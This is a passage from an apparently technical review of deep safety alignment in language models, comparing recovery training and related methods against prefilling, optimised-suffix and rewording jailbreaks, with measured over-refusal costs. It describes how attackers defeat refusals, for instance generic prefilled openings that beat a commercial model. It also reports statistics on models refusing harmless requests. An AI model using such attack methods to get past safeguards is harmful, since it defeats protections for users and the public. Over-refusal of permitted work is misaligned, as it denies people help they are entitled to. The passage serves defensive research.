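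That was reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that deeper alignment is possible and useful. They also had to start from a finished chat model because Meta had not published the data and procedure behind it, and they called this setup sub-optimal. But the recipe has since become the standard one for deep alignment, and later work has adopted its settings too.

### Results within the trained depth

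| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
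| Request disguised as a coding task | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The prefilled openings came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the training openings came from Llama-2. The model had therefore learned to recover from harmful text in another model's style and on requests it had not seen. Qi and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the top score of five, so the success rates depend on a strict definition of harm.

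The KL divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, though Qi and colleagues based their argument on the attack results.

The gains were smaller against an optimised suffix, a string of characters that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the request. The retrained model resisted these suffixes only partly, although the search pushes it towards an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", from which it should be able to recover. The attacker ran a new search against the retrained model, whereas the prefilled openings were fixed in advance. The recovery examples also contained no such suffixes, and a suffix may weaken the model's tendency to refuse at later positions as well as the first.

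Recovery training worked less well on a second model, Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues applied four prompt attacks to 50 AdvBench requests. Recovery training cut the average success rate from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma. About two-thirds of the drop on Gemma came from the suffix attack, whose success rate fell from 56% to 18%. The rates for two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request each fell by 10 points, while the rate for AutoDAN, which writes readable jailbreak prompts, rose from 92% to 94%. Training a model to abandon plainly harmful answers evidently does not always help when it has accepted a cleverly worded request.

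The improvement comes from training on harmful openings, not from the extra refusals alone. Qi and colleagues could not show this because they compared the retrained model only with the original. Lyu and colleagues ran the missing control. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with ordinary refusals, and another on the same requests with a 50-token harmful opening before each refusal. After a 25-token prefill, the first copy produced harmful output in 75.3% of cases and the second in 3.8%.

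### Varying the trained depth

Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with limits of 5, 25 and 50 tokens instead of 100, keeping the other settings the same, and tested each version with prefills of up to 160 tokens. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 HEx-PHI requests.

| Trained depth | 5 tokens prefilled | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
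| 5 | 3.0% | 8.8% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| 25 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Protection extends past the trained depth, but it weakens. The model trained to depth 5 still resisted most 10-token openings but had lost much of its advantage by 20 tokens. The model trained to depth 25 failed 22.7% of the time at 160 tokens, less than half the rate of the untreated model. Failure rates also levelled off, and the rate for the model trained to depth 50 hardly changed between 80 and 160 tokens.

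Deeper training seems to generalise better even when the harmful opening is the same multiple of the trained depth. A model trained to a depth of 25 tokens fails 20.9% of the time on an 80-token opening, while a model trained to a depth of 50 fails 14.8% of the time on a 160-token opening. Both openings are 3.2 times the trained depth. A model trained on harmful openings of many lengths may learn something closer to a general rule about abandoning harmful answers, though two results are weak evidence for that.

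Training to a greater depth did not always give better results. After five prefilled tokens, the model trained to depth 100 failed on 2.8% of 330 requests, compared with 0.9% for the model trained to depth 25. That is about nine failures against three, so the difference may be due to chance. Another plausible cause is that training to depth 100 spread the same number of recovery examples over more lengths of harmful opening, leaving 13 examples per length instead of about 51.

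Changing the limit changes both the longest opening and the amount of practice at each length, which weakens the whole comparison. In a companion experiment, Qi and colleagues kept the limit at 100 and varied the share of safety examples that had a harmful opening. It shows that the amount of practice matters a good deal.

| Share with a harmful opening | 40 tokens prefilled | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
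| 25% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 75% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

The model trained to depth 100 with a share of 25% failed 14.8% of the time at 160 tokens, the same rate as the model trained to depth 50 with a share of 50%. At 40 and 80 tokens, their failure rates were within a few points of each other. Two models with very different trained depths can therefore have much the same measured depth. Papers usually report only the trained depth, but the share matters too.

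The sweep does not settle how deep training should reach. The largest limit Qi and colleagues tried gave the best results on long openings, so the best value could be 100, 300 or the full length of the answer. They tested one small, now outdated model with one set of 256 examples. Their usefulness score also fell slightly with each increase in depth, so training as deep as possible is not necessarily best.

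### Openings longer than the training examples

Lyu and colleagues checked this kind of training on newer models. They trained on harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens rather than random lengths, weighted safety and ordinary examples equally, and tested on HEx-PHI with openings of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Model and training | 25 tokens prefilled | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
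| Llama-2-7B, 50-token openings | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 50-token openings | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 50-token openings | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |

All three models were trained only on 50-token harmful openings, but they did better on 25-token ones, so they had clearly learned more than to refuse at token 51. Longer harmful openings are harder to abandon, and training at one length lowers the failure rate at both shorter and longer lengths. As the openings grew longer, Llama-3.1 got sharply worse between 50 and 75 tokens, Llama-2 declined steadily, and Gemma-2 levelled off after 75.

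Lyu and colleagues' Llama-2 failed 20.9% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. Qi and colleagues' version, trained on harmful openings of random lengths up to 50 tokens, failed only 14.8% of the time after an opening of 160 tokens. Mixed lengths may well teach recovery better than a single length, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differ in the weight they give to safety. Lyu and colleagues mention random lengths as a natural variant but leave them for later work.

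Zhang and colleagues tested much longer openings, of up to 2,500 tokens. They took these from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to give long answers to harmful requests, averaging more than 3,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B with recovery training still refused 47% to 61% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% on any benchmark without that training. If the trained depth was 100 tokens, as in the original recipe, about half of the protection survived at five times that length.

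Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep alignment only moves the failure point later in the response and starts an arms race between attackers and trainers. A 50% refusal rate is indeed poor protection against someone who can prefill as much text as they like. But in all of these experiments, refusals decline gradually as the prefill gets longer, and the decline becomes more gradual as the trained depth grows. Each extension of the training also improves resistance to prefills well beyond the trained length, so trainers could do fairly well in such an arms race.

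Zhang and colleagues' figures are hard to compare with the others because of how they counted refusals. Their keyword search covered only the next 50 tokens, so later refusals and harmless digressions counted as failures. A refusal rate of 47% therefore doesn't mean that 53% of the responses were harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful outputs, which undercounts failures, so the 6.7% attack success at 160 tokens and the 47% refusal at 500 can't be read as points on the same trend.

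Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is the one commercial model in these tests. Zhang and colleagues describe it as strongly deep-aligned, but they had access to it only through its public interface and give no details of how Anthropic trained it. Its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 harmful tokens and fell towards 0–15% across the benchmarks as the openings grew longer. They also found that openings of 100 to 200 tokens could succeed with only generic or placeholder content, such as a promise of detailed instructions and a few headings, which an attacker can write without knowing the subject. Developers therefore can't assume that attackers will use only short openings such as "Sure, here is".

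### Harmful text that begins partway through

In all of these examples the harmful text starts at the first token. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when it starts later by cutting a proper refusal at a random point, inserting a harmful passage and letting the model continue. The Llama-2 trained on 50-token openings recovered much less reliably from these insertions than from harmful openings. It failed 18.4% of the time after 25 inserted tokens, compared with 3.8% when 25 harmful tokens came at the start. With 100 tokens the rates were 34.3% and 20.9%.

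Their remedy trains on the insertions themselves. For each example, the program tries 32 random positions in the refusal, inserts 50 harmful tokens at each, and computes

score = (average log-probability of the tokens that continue the harmful text) − (average log-probability of the likeliest of four short refusals)

A high score means that the model is much more likely to continue the harmful response than to refuse. The program picks the position with the highest score and trains the model to produce the refusal from there. That position changes as the model improves, so the program keeps training the model where it is weakest.

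On Llama-2, insertion training reduced failures under insertion to between 2.7% and 5.9%, depending on the length of the passage. When the harmful text came at the start, the model did about as well as the one trained on openings, failing 6.5% of the time at 25 tokens and 21.2% at 100. With 100-token openings, insertion training led to fewer failures than opening training on Llama-3.1 (23.1% against 29.0%) but more on Gemma-2 (29.2% against 22.6%). Insertion training also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes against Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%, but Lyu and colleagues did not run that test on the model trained on openings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the insertions.

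After 100 harmful tokens, the insertion-trained Llama-2 failed 21.2% of the time if those tokens opened the response and 5.9% if part of a refusal came before them. The model recovered more often in the second case even though the harmful text ended further from the start of the response, so distance from the start can't be the main obstacle. Recovery depends on how much harmful text the model has to abandon and on what came before that text, so a trained depth of "100 tokens" describes only one of the ways a response can go wrong.

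### Training without a depth setting

Two other methods deepen alignment without recovery examples, and so without a number that says how deep to go.

Kumar and colleagues kept the DPO loss and its pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and changed the order in which the model meets them. They started from models with no refusals and had each one answer every request in the training set. A program then turned the answer and the two responses of the pair into vectors that represent their meaning, and computed

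margin = similarity(model's answer, safe response) − similarity(model's answer, unsafe response)

A pair is easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe response. The pairs are sorted from easy to hard and split into three stages. Within each stage, training starts with only the easiest pairs and adds harder ones, quickly at first and then more slowly. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

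This procedure raised average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. The table shows how often prefilling attacks succeeded, broken down by the procedure's components.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Growing pool, fixed reference | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
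| Three stages, new references, random order within each | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Full method | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

No single ingredient accounts for the result, and on Qwen3 the combination did far better than any ingredient alone. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the "preferred" responses in one popular safety dataset were unsafe, and they removed those pairs. The cleaner data doesn't explain the result either, because standard DPO was trained on it too. In a smaller experiment with one run per size, the advantage over standard DPO across attacks grew from 5 percentage points on a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 26 or 27 points on models of 4 and 8 billion.

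Prefilling still succeeded in 15% to 29% of cases. The likely reason is that DPO makes token 80 of an unsafe answer less probable after the 79 before it, but none of the pairs shows the model what to write there instead. Recovery examples do, so the two approaches look complementary, and a developer could add such examples to the curriculum method's pairs. Qi and colleagues' figures are much lower, but the comparison is loose because they began with a model that already refused well.

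Bach and colleagues built their remedy on the base-favored tokens that they had counted. At each position of a harmful answer, they find the 100 tokens with the largest gap between the base model's score and the aligned model's, and penalise the square of the trained model's score for each of them. The penalty grows with the share of the vocabulary that the base model favours at that position. At the same time, the trained model learns to imitate a teacher whose scores are

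1.2 × aligned model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

The teacher makes the change from safety training a fifth larger at every position. The training data combined the 330 harmful pairs from HEx-PHI with grade-school math problems to preserve ability, and testing was done on AdvBench.

The penalty is a strange choice because minimizing a squared score pulls the score towards zero, which makes a token less likely if its score was positive but more likely if it was negative. The enlarged teacher pushes consistently in the intended direction, but Bach and colleagues do not report the separate effects of the penalty and the teacher.

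Their prefilling attack forced the model to begin with a complete target opening. With the method, the attack's success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The results vary widely, and the method worked best on Llama-2-7B, which was already the most resistant. One explanation is that the method can only amplify the changes that earlier safety training made. If that training barely changed the model's later tokens, or changed mostly their style, increasing that difference by a fifth will not produce a refusal.

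Bach and colleagues compared their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples only on Llama-2, where both nearly eliminated the prefilling attack. It succeeded 0.5% of the time with Bach and colleagues' method and 0.8% with Qi and colleagues'. Against optimised suffixes the rates were 0.4% and 1.6%, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so neither method is clearly better on that model. Bach and colleagues give one success rate per model rather than rates for different prefill lengths, so how many tokens of harmful text their models can recover from is unknown.

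## What deeper safety training costs

In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the deepest recovery training protected best against long harmful openings. A developer could go further and train a model to recover at every position of a response. But in tests, some models refused many more harmless requests after recovery training. The usual objection to deeper training is that it moves the model further from its base model and so damages its other abilities, though the theory behind this objection is weaker than it looks.

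### A penalty for failing to recover

Young adds a third term to the standard training objective, which becomes

λ · (expected harm) + μ · Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (chance of not recovering at position t) + (divergence from the base model)

The chance of not recovering is one minus the recovery probability for the next token. Training averages this chance over harmful openings that the developer supplies, so the model does not have to produce them itself. The number μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the discount γ sets how much weight later positions get. At γ = 1 all positions count equally, and at γ = 0.98 each counts 2% less than the one before.

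Beyond the harm horizon, where the expected harm no longer depends on what the model writes, Young solves for the best possible model exactly. Let p be the base model's recovery probability after a given opening, and let β = μγ^(t−1). Then

log-odds of recovery after training = log( p / (1 − p) ) + β

So the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds at each position, whatever the value of p. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is

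β × (new recovery probability) − log( 1 − p + p·e^β )

in nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.

If a base model recovers with probability 0.1% at every position, a penalty of strength 5 with no discount multiplies the odds of recovery by e⁵, or about 148. This raises the probability of recovery to 12.9% and produces a KL divergence from the base model of 0.51 nats per position. The model gets a new chance to recover at every token, so if the probability stays at 12.9%, it will recover within 20 tokens about 94% of the time, compared with 2% for the base model.

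A discount changes the picture. The table uses the same base model.

| Strength μ | Recovery per position, no discount | Cost per position, no discount | Last position with at least 5% recovery, discount 0.98 | Recovery at position 101, discount 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.04 nats | none | 0.15% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.51 nats | 12 | 0.19% |
| 7 | 52.3% | 2.92 nats | 29 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.43 nats | 46 | 0.38% |

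At strength 5, recovery falls below 5% after 12 tokens, and by position 101 it is barely above the base model's 0.1%. Young gives a formula for the opening length at which recovery falls to a chosen level δ:

1 + [ log μ − log( log-odds of δ − log-odds of p ) ] / log(1/γ)

The reach depends on the logarithm of μ, so doubling μ always adds the same number of tokens, about 34 when γ is 0.98. Raising γ instead extends the reach without adding pressure at the first position. At strength 5, moving γ from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the reach, from 12 tokens to 24.

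If the penalty is strong enough and has no discount, no opening is long enough to defeat the model, provided that the base model's probability of recovering never falls below some minimum. That minimum may be tiny deep inside a harmful answer. Young calculates that if it is one in a million, the penalty needs a strength of 13.8 at that position just to give the model an even chance of recovering.

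These formulas describe the best possible model, which training may take a long time to reach. The penalty's push on the log-odds is μ × p × (1 − p), which is only 0.005 for the base model in the example. Training on the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues minimises −log p instead, which gives a push of 1 − p, or 0.999. Young offers the penalty as a theoretical grounding for recovery examples, but the examples train recovery much more strongly when it is rare.

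### The claim of unbounded cost

Young shows that the total divergence beyond the horizon is at most proportional to μ² / (1 − γ²). This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and Young concludes that uniform depth "requires unbounded total KL divergence". The conclusion is true of a response of unlimited length, where each further position adds another 0.51 nats at strength 5.

Because real responses end, the total for uniform depth is finite. It grows in proportion to length and is large by this measure, at about 255 nats over 500 tokens. No penalty, however strong, can add more than −log p per position, which is 6.9 nats here. With a discount of 0.98, the total is only about 5 nats for a response of any length.

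Even 255 nats overstates the divergence, because it is summed over harmful openings that an aligned model almost never writes. The divergence term in the objective averages over the model's own responses, while the recovery penalty averages over the developer's collection. Young addresses this mismatch in an appendix, where the exact solution multiplies β by the ratio of how often an opening occurs in the collection to how often the model reaches it.

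That correction is large. Suppose the model begins to comply with harmful requests one time in 1,000, and the collection consists of the openings it would write when it does. The effective strength is then 5,000 instead of 5. Even with a discount of 0.98, recovery stays above 5% for 354 tokens instead of 12. The cost per position can't exceed 6.9 nats, and it applies to only one in 1,000 responses, so it averages less than 0.007 nats.

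With the proper weighting, the objective gives little reason to expect deeper safety training to reduce capability. A model could in principle behave exactly like its base model on every harmless text and still abandon every harmful one. Real models fall short of this because they use the same weights for both. Training that makes "I cannot" more likely halfway through a bomb recipe may also make it more likely halfway through a chemistry lesson. Only the second change deprives ordinary users of a useful answer, yet both may add the same number of nats. Researchers therefore have to test the model on harmless requests to find out how deeper training affects its usefulness.

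### Measured losses

Qi and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Recovery training lowered the win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 51.8% to 49.5%, and they concluded that usefulness was largely intact. But the training included Alpaca instructions, which protected performance on roughly the kind of request that AlpacaEval tests.

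Over-refusal tends to appear on harmless requests that look dangerous, so general tests can miss it. The standard test for it is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts worded like unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences for language models that do not write strictly from left to right. With these defences, models refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming problems, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

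*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) has the most informative figures on recovery training. Sharma and Trivedi applied Qi and colleagues' method to two Llama models, and trained other copies on the same 70 harmful requests with ordinary refusals. Comparing the two kinds of training separates the drawbacks of depth from those of further safety training. Each figure for a trained model in the table is an average of three runs.

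| Model and training | XSTest prompts answered | Ordinary requests answered | Instruction-following score | Knowledge score | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 87.6% | 99.0% | 62.5% | 67.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusals | 85.6% | 99.3% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recovery examples | 74.4% | 93.8% | 59.7% | 67.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 63.2% | 98.0% | 25.5% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
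| Llama-2-7B, ordinary refusals | 59.3% | 96.6% | 28.6% | 47.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, recovery examples | 46.9% | 91.9% | 28.4% | 47.7% | 84.0% |

On both models, recovery training lowered XSTest scores by 11 to 12 points more than training on ordinary refusals did. The drop on ordinary requests is smaller but probably matters more. Llama-3.1 went from leaving one in 100 unanswered to one in 16, even though the training data again included ordinary instructions.

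Deeper training hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although Young had suggested that deep alignment might sacrifice some fluency or knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi computed those scores from the probabilities of the answer letters, so refusals could not affect them. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but to refuse more often.

Sharma and Trivedi also trained Llama-3.1 on openings of 10 harmful tokens, followed by "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" and a refusal. That version answered 82.7% of XSTest and 98.9% of ordinary requests, and refused 73.6% of jailbreaks. It seems to keep most of the safety benefit while refusing far fewer harmless requests. However, the two recipes differ in more than depth, and the jailbreak results varied between runs by about 8 to 10 points, which is more than the gap between the recipes' averages.

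Zhang and colleagues got mixed results. Their Llama-2 with recovery training refused more harmless requests than the original, which is consistent with the table. Their Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 14.0% before the training, a difference of about three prompts. Gemma's refusal rate on seven general benchmarks never changed by more than half a percentage point. They nevertheless write that deep alignment "substantially increases over-refusal", often to double-digit rates, although Gemma's double-digit rate on XSTest was slightly higher before the training.

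One possible reason for the difference is that the training changed Gemma less. It also did little to protect Gemma against attacks that reword the request, so both its benefits and its drawbacks may have been small. The starting model matters too. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) compared several other defences and found that their effects on over-refusal differed only slightly on the newer Qwen3, where the model's own alignment mostly determined the result. It is unclear whether recovery training would have equally small drawbacks on such a model, because the measurements come from open models of seven to nine billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

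### Why harmless requests suffer

Ordinary safety training already makes models refuse some harmless prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of attacks after this training, but refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. The paper's explanation is that training a model to give a response to one prompt also makes that response more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model's weights treat the two prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) adds that harmful requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that wording too.

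Recovery examples, which begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, plausibly make models more likely to refuse harmless requests. The harmful text can contain numbered steps, lists of materials and measured quantities, which also occur in recipes and repair manuals. The model therefore has many more harmless cues that it could learn to associate with refusal, and they appear in the middle of a response, which ordinary refusal training barely covers.

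The wording of the refusal matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on different arrangements of the two parts.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered |
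|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence first, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Stock sentence in the middle | 58% | 3% |
| Stock sentence at the end | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% |

Dropping the stock sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, with little loss of safety, though compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

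These responses contain no harmful text, so the position of the stock sentence in them is not a trained depth. Still, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples all switch to a stock refusal. If the stock sentence itself causes much of the over-refusal, a developer might reduce it without changing the depth by having the examples switch to a specific explanation instead. Kim and Kim did not test that.

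### Long answers about harmful subjects

A model that has learned to break off at token 300 can wrongly cut short a harmless response only if the response is that long. The risk is highest for responses that quote or discuss harmful material at length, such as a history of a poisoning case, a summary of extremist propaganda for moderators, or an analysis of malicious code. Much of their first 300 tokens may look like a harmful answer.

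XSTest barely tests this case because its prompts are short questions, many of which invite a short reply. Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring it by tracking refusals on harmless tasks at depths of up to 600 tokens. They report that recovery training increased false refusals and that its results became less stable as depth grew. But most of those tasks were mathematics, programming and factual questions, where a long answer contains nothing that resembles harmful text. They also do not distinguish refusing at the start from stopping partway through, which matters because a user who loses the second half of a long report may be worse off than one who gets a refusal at once.

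No one has measured how often, per token, a model wrongly breaks off its response in such texts. Even a very low rate would add up over a long response, as false alarms do when a system checks its output repeatedly. Until someone measures that rate, the side effects found at a trained depth of 100 tokens are not a safe guide to those at 1,000.

### When breaking off is the wrong target

Recovery examples teach the model to end in only one way, by refusing immediately. Refusing immediately makes the most sense when the model hasn't yet written the harmful part. A list of materials is much less useful to an attacker without quantities and assembly steps, so a model that stops after the list may prevent most of the harm. It also doesn't have to judge which of the remaining parts would be safe to give.

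The case for training recovery weakens as the answer nears completion. A refusal beyond the harm horizon doesn't reduce the harm score, yet the recovery penalty still applies to every failure to refuse. Young derives the exact formulas for this region. Recovery there is worth the trade-off only if the harm score stops changing before the real harm is complete. The evidence on scoring models makes this plausible, but a scoring model that tracked harm to the end of the response would address the problem more directly.

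Before the horizon, the two pressures act together. The ideal model multiplies each token's base probability by

exp( −λ × expected harm after that token + β, if it is a recovery token )

A recovery token usually also lowers the expected harm. Young notes that recovery and harm reduction can conflict, for example when an incoherent refusal would increase the harm. Young also concedes that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than completing the response with context.

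A model that stops partway through a response can leave the reader with only the harmful part. For example, a security report may describe a flaw before the repair, and an article on medical myths may state a false claim before refuting it. In these cases, it is better for the model to continue or go straight to the repair or refutation.

An attacker can exploit a model that finishes with context by asking for dangerous instructions followed by a warning, then ignoring the warning. So the right ending depends on whether the remaining text would add to the harm or reduce it. A list of recovery tokens can't capture that distinction. Under such a list, "Sorry" is a success and "This mixture is toxic" is a failure, and even the word "I" at the start of any first-person sentence may count as a recovery.

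### Training for safe answers in place of refusals

OpenAI has moved away from treating refusal as the goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. According to the paper, refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, so its response can depend on how a request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

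Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In a second stage it writes its own responses, and two scoring models rate each one from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

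A severe violation gets a safety score of 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it is not very helpful. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the same goal, so the model can increase its reward even when it must withhold what the user asked for.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on the rest. On openly malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate trial on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe,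 compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

GPT-5's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method. In that comparison, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model on the biological prompts and about half a point more helpful.

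The method does not settle how deep training should reach. The model still learns from responses it writes itself, so its training will rarely include the middle of a harmful answer, and the tests used ordinary requests with no prefilled openings. But the method could improve how recovery examples end. They could switch from a harmful opening to a safe, general answer or a warning, and a similar reward could teach the model to choose between the two. That might preserve more usefulness at a given depth, though the reader would already have seen the harmful opening.

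### The missing exchange rate

Suppose that all these costs were known precisely. The best depth would still not follow from them. Let w be the amount of lost usefulness that a developer would accept to avoid one unit of harm. The value of training to depth d is then

w × (harm avoided at depth d) − (usefulness lost at depth d)

If each extra token of depth avoids less harm than the last and has at least as large a downside, the best depth is the point where w times the next token's benefit equals its downside. A larger w moves that point further into the response. Without a value for w, no single depth is best, and we can only list the possible tradeoffs. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together, which is the right way to identify those tradeoffs but doesn't determine which one to choose.

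Sharma and Trivedi's results show how much the trade-off depends on how common jailbreak attempts are. Compared with ordinary refusal training, recovery training led Llama-3.1 to refuse 8.3 more jailbreaks in every 100 and to leave 5.5 more ordinary requests in every 100 unanswered. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, 100,000 requests include 100 attempts. Recovery training stops about eight more of them and turns away about 5,500 more ordinary requests, or some 660 for each additional attempt stopped. If one request in ten is an attempt, that ratio falls to about six. The jailbreak results vary so much between runs that the true ratios could be far from these, but the ratio would still fall as attempts became more common.

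Whether 660 unanswered requests are too many depends on what the attempt would have produced. That number seems absurdly high for preventing a fake news headline but low for preventing a workable route to a biological weapon. Using a single depth for all requests therefore implies accepting the same number of unanswered requests to prevent very different harms.

The formulas examined above also contain exchange rates. Young's μ sets how many nats of divergence a failure to recover is worth, and the theory gives the recovery probability that follows from μ but no way to choose μ. OpenAI's reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety earns the same reward as a perfectly safe one scoring 0.45 for helpfulness. That rate is definite and open to debate, although much of the judgement is hidden in how the scoring model decides that an answer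 deserves 0.5. Neither rate is expressed in tokens, so to turn one into a depth, a developer would also need to know how much harm each further stretch of a response adds and how often the model goes on to write it.

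## The Markov chain theory of the best depth

Kao and colleagues have proposed a theory for identifying the best depth. In February 2025, they published what they call the first theoretical result on the question, and in December they presented a revised version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, at the NeurIPS conference. They model a language model as a Markov chain and work out which refusals a given amount of training can make permanent. In the February version, the depth they call optimal is the greatest depth that the training can secure, which is not the same as the depth a developer should want.

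### Markov chains and absorbing states

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. A transition matrix lists those chances, with a row for each current state and a column for each possible next state. Every row adds up to 1. A state is absorbing if the chain cannot leave it.

A language model fits this description if each state is the whole text so far, because the text determines the probability of every next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a memory of only ten tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ states. Kao and colleagues therefore illustrate their results with chains of two to four states, in which "refusing" might be one state and "writing something else" another. But two texts that both count as refusing can have very different chances of turning harmful, so the small chain's current state may not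 contain enough information to predict the next one.

They define safety as a limit on the chance of ever reaching a harmful state. Let Q hold the chances of moving between the harmless states from which harm is still possible, let H hold the chances of moving from those states straight to a harmful one, and let p be the probabilities of starting in each state. The chance of ever reaching harm is

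p · (I − Q)⁻¹ · H · 1

where I is the identity matrix and the final 1 stands for a column of ones that adds up the harmful states. The inverse matrix gives the average number of visits to each harmless state along the way. A model is safe if this chance stays below a small number ε for every possible starting point. That is a demanding definition, and a good one for studying depth, since an attacker who prefills a response is choosing the starting point.

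### Training as repeated changes to the matrix

In this theory, fine-tuning changes the transition matrix directly. After training step T the matrix is

Q_T = Q₀ + α · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T) · B

Q₀ is the matrix before training, and the bias matrix B gives the direction in which training pushes each entry. The learning rate α sets the size of the push. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes each push smaller than the one before, so the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). (The paper first gives a formula with only the latest push, α · γ^T · B, under which a model would drift back to where it started as training went on. The proofs use the sum.)

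For a refusal state r, the bias towards staying, B(r,r), must be positive, and the bias towards moving to any other state s, B(r,s), must be negative. The main theorem concerns a chosen tolerance δ. State r becomes δ-absorbing, meaning that the chance of staying is within δ of 1 and the chance of moving to any other state is at most δ, if

T > log( δ(1 − γ) ) / log γ − 1

α > (largest entry of Q₀) × (1 − γ) / min( B(r,r), −B(r,s) )

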